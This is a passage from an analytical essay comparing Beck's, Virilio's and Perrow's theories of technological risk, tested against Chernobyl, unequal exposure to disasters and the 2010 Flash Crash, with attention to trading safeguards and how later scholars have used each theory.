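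In *World at Risk*, a 2008 lecture in Seoul, Beck extends the argument to terrorism, where he thinks calculating the probability of a loss no longer works. American insurers mostly stopped covering terrorism after paying out more than $30 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they returned after Congress agreed in 2002 to share future losses. They were no better at predicting attacks than before, but their losses were now limited. Whether a danger is insurable therefore depends partly on what the government will pay for, so insurability is a poor test of how dangerous a technology is.

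Perrow's complaint that insurers can neglect inspections gives another reason to doubt the test. His example is a large reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, which earned so much by moving premiums between currencies that it took on riskier properties to collect more premiums. More of these properties burned or exploded, but the currency gains more than covered the claims, and the public suffered the consequences. In Beck's theory, private insurance breaks down when dangers become too large, but Perrow's reinsurer profited from insuring dangers of ordinary size while making them worse.

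Virilio agrees with Beck that the worst catastrophes are beyond insurance. In his text for the 2002 exhibition, he describes a general catastrophe, both natural and man-made, that belongs to no particular technology or region and far exceeds what insurers now cover. Chernobyl is his emblem for it. He also cites figures from a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, reported in *Le Monde* on 24 February 2001, as "proof" that industrial society has increased the danger. Natural catastrophes had done more of the damage during the 1990s, but by the time of the study man-made disasters accounted for 70 per cent.

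This figure cannot support his conclusion, because the man-made share of damage rises whenever natural disasters cause less damage. In a hypothetical year when fires and explosions cost $7 billion and storms and earthquakes cost $3 billion, the man-made share is 70 per cent. If fires and explosions cost the same the next year but a hurricane brings natural losses to $30 billion, the share falls to 19 per cent, although industry is just as dangerous. Virilio treats one reversal as the trend of a whole century. The study also counted only disasters that cost more than $35 million, so it left out the many small accidents that kill people without destroying much property.

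The figure also doesn't measure the losses Beck meant, which are too large for private insurance. A reinsurer mostly studies losses that its industry might have to pay. Chernobyl would barely appear in a ranking by insured losses, because the Soviet state owned the plant and bore the cost. Matthewman, who also thinks that accidents are growing in scale, cites a count of almost half a million deaths, 2.5 billion people affected and $690 billion in losses. Industrial accidents alone could not have affected 2.5 billion people, so the count must include floods, droughts and other natural disasters. It is therefore little evidence of whether technology is becoming more dangerous.

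### Responsibility and politics

Beck uses polluted soil to show how responsibility gets lost. Farmers spread the chemicals, but European farm policy pushes them to produce as much as possible. Chemical companies sell the products, the authorities license them, and scientists advise the authorities. Everyone involved can point to someone else, so people end up blaming "the system".

Chernobyl is at most a partial counterexample. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two of its senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp, but the designers of the control rods did not stand trial with them. Responsibility for the illnesses that came later is much harder to assign. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Many people in this group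 would have developed cancer anyway, so doctors usually cannot tell which deaths the reactor caused, and a victim's family may have no way of proving it.

Beck expects these failures to change politics, a process he calls reflexive modernization. By "reflexive" he mainly means that modern society has to deal with the results of its own success, whether or not anyone reflects on them. Companies and laboratories used to decide for themselves what to make and how. Once people see the side effects as dangerous, those decisions become public issues, and citizens' groups use one set of experts to challenge another. Beck thinks this extends democracy, though he warned in 1987 that fear of disaster could lead to a "legitimate" totalitarianism.

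Beck's proposal in that essay was modest. He wanted engineers and scientists to have a right to criticise the technology of their own firms and professions, and he wanted trade unions to fight for it as they had once fought for the right to strike. Such a right might help, but it would not have prevented Three Mile Island, where an engineer wrote a warning that nobody passed on to the plants. Perrow is more useful on this point, and Beck seems to have known it. In a footnote he recommends an article by Perrow in *Soziale Welt*, the journal Beck edited, for its advice on how organisations can avoid or contain such dangers.

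### Anticipating a catastrophe and living through one

In the 1986 book Beck uses "risk" loosely, sometimes for radioactivity itself and sometimes for the possibility of future harm. Metzler complains that Beck never clearly separates risk from danger. By 2008 Beck had settled on a definition: "Risk means, not catastrophe but anticipated catastrophe". A risk in this sense can change politics before any catastrophe has happened. Beck's example is the Australian election of 2007, in which climate change mattered to voters although few of them could have experienced its effects directly.

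Virilio's accident is the event itself, and he expects speed to leave politics no time to respond. In *Speed and Politics* he had argued that as missiles became faster, governments had less time to decide, until machines would have to decide for them. This is a serious problem for any danger that unfolds in minutes, such as a missile attack, because a parliament has no time to debate a response.

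The Chernobyl explosion took seconds, but the fallout took about two days to reach Sweden and did harm for decades. Virilio himself calls the accident a "long-term drama", which makes it a strange example for his theory that worldwide accidents come from the speed of light. Politicians had time to act. West Germany created an environment ministry within six weeks, and by September governments had agreed on a treaty requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987. In 2011, after Fukushima, Beck sat on the German commission that recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. France had the same cloud overhead in 1986 but went on building reactors. Anticipating a catastrophe can renew politics, as Beck says, but it doesn't determine what people will decide.

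Virilio and Beck also worry about different failures of the media. Virilio thinks television blinds people by repeating disasters, as much as the Soviet Union did by hiding them until Chernobyl. Beck fears silence more, because without public information nobody would know there was radiation to avoid. He was right in the case of Chernobyl, because although frequent reports about contaminated milk may have frightened people, parents also learned from them what not to give their children.

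The two men's views overlap, since Virilio also meant his museum to make people anticipate accidents. But Beck better explains how a possible catastrophe can affect the present. Virilio treats a possible catastrophe as already real, while Beck says that risks are both real and unreal, because the catastrophe has not happened but people already act because they expect it. This explains why land prices fall near a planned nuclear plant. Beck also admits that the expectation itself can do harm. In the 2008 lecture he describes how the SARS outbreak gave authoritarian governments in Asia a new justification for controlling people.

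### Unequal exposure

Beck's best-known sentence is "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". Rich people can avoid hunger, but they breathe the same air as everyone else. He also describes a boomerang effect, in which dangers eventually reach those who profit from producing them. Intensive farming, for example, ruins the soil the farmer depends on.

Matthewman objects that disasters affect people very unequally. In the three decades from 1963, he reports, over 90 per cent of major disasters happened outside the Western world. In the 1990s, 96 per cent of the people killed by hazards and 99 per cent of those otherwise affected lived outside North America and Europe. Roughly 82 per cent of the world's people lived outside those regions, so these percentages exaggerate the inequality, but a person there was still about five times as likely to be killed, and more than twenty times as likely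 to be affected, as someone in North America or Europe. The figure for major disasters is weaker evidence, because a disaster could qualify by costing one per cent of a country's GDP. A flood that did so in a small, poor country might do less damage in dollars than one that would not qualify in the United States.

The figures are also a poor test of Beck's claim because they include many deaths from storms, floods and earthquakes, while he was writing about dangers that industry creates. Poverty makes natural disasters deadlier, as Matthewman says, but this does not show how evenly radiation or smog is distributed. Matthewman's figures for road deaths are more relevant, since cars are an industrial product and 90 per cent of these deaths happen in the developing world. But cars are not an invisible danger that crosses borders, so these figures do not test the strongest part of Beck's claim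 either.

Chernobyl tests Beck's claim that modern risks are democratic, and its effects were not very democratic. People in Munich had to consider whether lettuce and milk were safe. People near the reactor lost their homes, and Eurozine's *Commemorating the Chernobyl disaster* describes millions of survivors who have had to keep living on contaminated land. It applies Beck's phrase "anthropological shock" to them, although Beck had used it for West Germans who could no longer trust their senses. The two groups were exposed to very different amounts of radiation and had very different chances of escaping it.

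Beck accepted that some risks were unequal. The same chapter of *Risk Society* mentions Bhopal and the transfer of dangerous factories to poor countries. It says that poverty "attracts an unfortunate abundance of risks", and that rich people can buy some safety by moving house or choosing their food. But Beck argued that these options disappear as the dangers grow, since all classes in a town get their water from the same pipes. Metzler calls his forecast of democratised risk a half-truth, which seems fair, though she is thinking more of the continuing effect of family background and education in Germany than of exposure to pollution.

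By 2008 Beck had changed his emphasis, calling risk and inequality two sides of the same coin because some people make the decisions and profit from them while others suffer the side effects. He said that rich countries export danger to places whose governments will keep quiet about it, and that "the poorest of the poor" live in the deadliest parts of the world risk society. He thereby concedes most of what Matthewman says and is left with the narrower claim that wealth cannot fully protect people from certain dangers, such as fallout and climate change. That claim is compatible with Matthewman's figures, but it is no longer a reason to expect class differences to matter less.

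## The 2010 Flash Crash and the judgement of later risk scholars

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is a much better test of Virilio's theory than Chernobyl, because Chernobyl's fallout spread only as fast as the wind. By 2010, computer programs did more than half of American share trading. Prices collapsed within minutes, and Virilio had long thought that programmed trading could set off a worldwide accident.

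### What happened on 6 May

Staff at the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, jointly wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records.

The crash began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Anyone who sells E-minis gains if share prices fall, so an investor who owns many shares can sell E-minis as protection. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. Its computer program was set to sell a number of contracts equal to 9 per cent of those traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

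At first there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little. Others bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall in prices into the stock market. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes the next stage in *How to Make Money in Microseconds*, published in the London Review of Books. At about 2:41 the fast traders' computers began selling what they had bought, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This "hot potato" trading, as the regulators called it, also inflated the volume measured by the mutual fund's program, which was set to sell 9 per cent of that volume. Trading of 27,000 contracts therefore called for about 2,400 more sales, twelve times the number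 the fast traders had absorbed.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago exchange's computers then automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds to guard against a chain of automatic sales. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to rise.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' systems shut down automatically after unusually large price movements, and at other firms people pressed a stop button. For some shares, the only remaining quotes were ones that official dealers had posted at one cent or $99,999.99, only to meet their duty to quote a price. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, sold for a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per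 cent away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had been before the fall.

The huge sale alone does not explain the crash, because the market had absorbed two sales at least as large during the previous year. The program also went on selling until 2:51, and it sold its last 40,000 contracts more than twice as fast as its first 35,000, while the price was rising. During the crash, there were fewer willing buyers than before. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and other short-term dealers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund wanted to sell. They also found that the fast traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before it, so their computers had not gone out of control.

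In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

### A normal accident in a market

MacKenzie uses Perrow's theory to explain why the crash worried him. A trader had written on an industry forum that the five-second pause gave people "ample time" to consider their positions, and nobody there disagreed. MacKenzie thinks five seconds is very short for a person, and he regards a market that moves this fast as tightly coupled. He also thinks the market as a whole is at least moderately complex. Trading on a single exchange is simple enough for a program to recognise a dangerous fall, but automated trading and the regulators' own rules linked the 50 or so exchanges and other venues where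 Americans were trading shares.

Matthewman overstates MacKenzie's view by reporting that MacKenzie found automated trading ripe for normal accidents. MacKenzie called Perrow's theory useful but said it had never been systematically tested, and he thought it unclear whether automated trading was more dangerous than the human trading it replaced. The limited evidence suggested that automation made prices steadier, and it had certainly made trading cheaper. A dealer's margin on a share, once as much as 25 cents, had often fallen to one cent.

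Min and Borch (2022) argue in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that the crash had the properties of a normal accident and that the safeguards made it worse, as Perrow would have expected. As prices fell, computers at the New York Stock Exchange began running several seconds late. Trading firms could no longer tell whether the prices they were receiving were correct, so many of their programs shut down as a precaution. Other orders went to the rival exchange Nasdaq, whose systems could not handle the extra volume.

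But the five-second halt in Chicago was also a safeguard, and it worked. It stopped buyers and sellers at the same time but still let traders enter new orders, so buyers were waiting when the market reopened. When one firm switches off its own program, by contrast, it withdraws its offers to buy while others go on selling. Perrow's warning about safety devices therefore seems right for safeguards that protect one participant but too pessimistic for a safeguard that covers a whole market.

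The crash also does not quite fit Perrow's definition, which requires several failures to interact. The computer delays in New York were a failure, but the mutual fund's program and most of the other programs did what their owners had asked. Leveson and colleagues criticise Perrow for assuming that an accident requires something to fail. Their counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft that crashed on Mars. Its legs gave off a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software each worked as specified, but nobody had considered how they would interact. The Flash Crash resembles this accident more than Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open.

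Min and Borch also considered whether trading firms could become high reliability organisations. With colleagues, they conducted 189 interviews in the industry, and they closely studied one London firm, Tyler Capital, where a machine-learning system devises the trading strategies. They think such firms should adopt the habits that the Berkeley researchers found on aircraft carriers. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, shows what can happen without them. In August 2012, dormant code in its system became active and sent out millions of mistaken orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

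Yet a careful firm can make the market less stable. Trading firms have a "kill switch" that cancels all their outstanding orders. It is sensible for one firm to use it when prices look wrong, but if they all do so on the same afternoon, nobody is left to buy. Min and Borch conclude that good practice inside firms has to go together with regulation of the market, and they fault both theories for treating an organisation or a plant as largely cut off from its surroundings. This limitation also separates Perrow's theory from Virilio's worldwide accident. Min and Borch overcome it for one industry by showing how the firms are connected, which Virilio never did in any detail.

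### Matthewman's case against Virilio

Virilio saw the Flash Crash as a forerunner of the integral accident. In 2013 Matthewman used the crash to evaluate Virilio's theory, objecting that people were able to halt trading and cancel trades, that regulation made a difference, that the authorities later added safeguards, and that the market recovered within the day.

The point about halting trade is only partly right. The halt that mattered was automatic, and no committee could have met in time to order it at 2:45. This supports Virilio's view that speed leaves people too little time to decide. But people had designed the halt in advance, and people used the pause to come back and buy, so speed had not removed human control altogether.

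Unlike nuclear fallout, trades can be cancelled, and this is the clearest difference between a market crash and a nuclear accident. After the Flash Crash, however, the exchanges cancelled only trades that were at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price, so a small investor whose automatic order had sold a share at half its value had to accept the loss.

Matthewman's argument about regulation is better than it first appears, because the rules helped determine how the crash unfolded. MacKenzie explains that in the old trading rooms, the New York exchange's official dealers had privileged information about other people's orders, and in return they had to keep buying with their own money when sellers outnumbered buyers. Electronic trading removed most of both the privilege and the duty. Dealers could then meet what remained of the duty by offering to buy Accenture shares for a cent. Faster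 computers would not have produced that price without a rule that accepted such an offer as genuine.

After the crash, American regulators strengthened the automatic trading halts, and in 2014 they set new standards for the exchanges' technology. European rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to test their trading programs. Flash crashes still happened. In October 2014 the price of US government bonds rose sharply for six minutes and fell back in the next six, for no apparent reason. But regulators were learning from a crash they had survived, much as Virilio's railway engineers learned from collisions.

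Matthewman also complains more generally that Virilio prefers suggestion to evidence and studies the political economy of speed without that of wealth. He thinks this results in grand theory about "general conditions that do not exist", which overlooks how crises arise from the economic system itself. Kellner made a similar criticism about capital in 1999, and high-frequency trading strengthens the complaint. Firms pay for speed because the first computer to detect a price difference gets the profit. In 2011, renting a single rack for a computer beside an exchange's own machines could cost $10,000 a month.

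Those rents also count against Virilio's belief that communication at the speed of light makes distance irrelevant. The New York exchange's computers are in New Jersey, about 800 miles from Chicago, and light takes at least four milliseconds to travel that far. Most people would not notice the delay, but a fast trader in Chicago would lose to one in the same building as the computers. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, location matters more to these firms than it did when trading was slow.

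Matthewman is a little unfair to Virilio about wealth. In *Speed and Politics*, Virilio wrote that the people at the top own the fast means of travel, which is a reasonable starting point for a study of who profits from fast trading. But he did not do that study, and his later remarks about markets are mostly about the machines.

Matthewman credits Virilio with drawing attention to the accidents that threaten closely connected societies. This seems fair, although Virilio's warnings about markets were less prophetic than they may appear. He warned about programmed trading in the 1990s, after many people had already blamed it for the stock market crash of October 1987.

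### Can a crash that ended the same day be a forerunner?

The quick recovery shows that the Flash Crash was not itself an integral accident, but it does not rule out that the crash was a forerunner of one. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse did little harm, yet it was clearly a forerunner of Three Mile Island, because an engineer could say that the same event would be serious in a reactor running at full power.

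Virilio's claim needs a similar explanation of what would have to be different for a market crash to become worldwide and spread beyond finance. Timing could be part of it. At 2:45 p.m. in New York, the European stock exchanges had closed and those in East Asia had not opened. If prices had collapsed just before the American market closed at four, they would have had no time to recover, and Asian investors would have woken to a crash that nobody could explain. Some of them would surely have sold. It is much harder to see how the crash would then have disabled power stations or hospitals, as an accident that "integrates all others" would have to.

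This scenario also shows that local time still matters, although Virilio thought world time had replaced it. The E-mini trades almost around the clock, but most share trading still stops at night, which gives people some of the slack that Perrow looked for.

Later small crashes are weak evidence for Virilio's theory. Min and Borch cite estimates that about fourteen miniature flash crashes happen on an average trading day in the United States. That would be roughly 3,500 a year, nearly all of them unnoticed. If every one counted as a forerunner of catastrophe, the term would mean very little. But a long run of harmless crashes does not prove that the next one will be harmless.

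A further difficulty is that Virilio found signs of the integral accident in almost every financial crisis. He told Oliveira that the 1987 crash was a possible symptom of it, and he called the Asian crisis of 1997 "almost" one. Courtois and Guerrin (2008) report in their introduction to *Paul Virilio on the crisis*, a *Le Monde* interview, that he considered that year's banking crisis the fullest example of his theory. In an interview that Rhuthmos published in French, he called the financial crisis an integral accident of the economic system and said the right comparison was with 1987, when computers had linked the banks, not with 1929.

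The comparison with 1987 is doubtful. Computers helped banks package and sell bad mortgages before 2008, but the loans went bad over many months, and regulators had plenty of time to act. MacKenzie blames banks that were too big to fail and lightly regulated institutions that did the work of banks. Several scholars had applied Perrow's theory to the same crisis, but Perrow himself refused to count it as a normal accident because he thought financiers' wrongdoing had caused it. Unlike Perrow, Virilio was rarely willing to say that a famous disaster did not fit his theory, and a theory that every crash confirms cannot help anyone judge which crashes are dangerous.

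### What researchers have used each theory for

Virilio's examples outside finance are just as varied. He treated the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a worldwide accident because television showed them live around the globe. On that reading, an accident can be planned, and it can be worldwide even if the physical destruction is confined to a few places. The term covers both a hijacking and a software fault. An artist or a critic may find that connection interesting, but it gives a sociologist no way to begin explaining why some systems fail and others do not.

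A reviewer in *Times Higher Education* made a related criticism of *The Great Accelerator*, a late book in which Virilio discusses high-speed trading alongside the Large Hadron Collider and the sprinter Usain Bolt. The reviewer thought his polemical style was both the book's greatest strength and its major weakness, since he offers little sustained analysis and often leaves his terms undefined. This matters because Virilio's phrase about ever-smaller units of time covers both sprinting and high-speed trading, though only trading can produce a flash crash. Officials time a sprinter to a hundredth of a second, but nothing else happens as a result. Trading programs act on far smaller differences, and other programs react to what they do.

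Beck has been useful to safety researchers in a different way. Leveson and colleagues cite him at the start of their article for the idea that modern societies have to manage risks of their own making, and again when they discuss reaching agreement with less powerful or more vulnerable groups. They do not test his claims in either place, but use them to describe the setting in which engineers work and the people whom engineers might overlook. This is a reasonable use of Beck because he wrote about politics and gave no method for examining a machine.

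They criticize Perrow much more harshly, because he wrote enough about machines for engineers to dispute his claims, but they still call his identification of complexity and coupling a substantial and important contribution. Min and Borch likewise chose the older debate between Perrow and the Berkeley researchers over newer work on resilience, because it let them study the market and the single firm together. Using it, they found that a precaution taken by one firm can create a hazard for another, and they made a recommendation that regulators could act on.

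MacKenzie later described the Flash Crash in his own terms. In a review of MacKenzie's 2021 book *Trading at the Speed of Light*, Astley reports that he treats the crash as an example of the "unruly materiality" of large technical systems. Others have applied Perrow's ideas to artificial intelligence. Min and Borch cite a conceptual study by Maas (2018) of normal accidents in automated systems that use AI, and they use Tyler Capital as a working case. Its staff had tried to apply high reliability principles throughout the firm, including checks on the data from which its system learned and measures to stop the system from manipulating the market. The firm still had incidents, and Min and Borch doubt that its procedures could anticipate every disaster.
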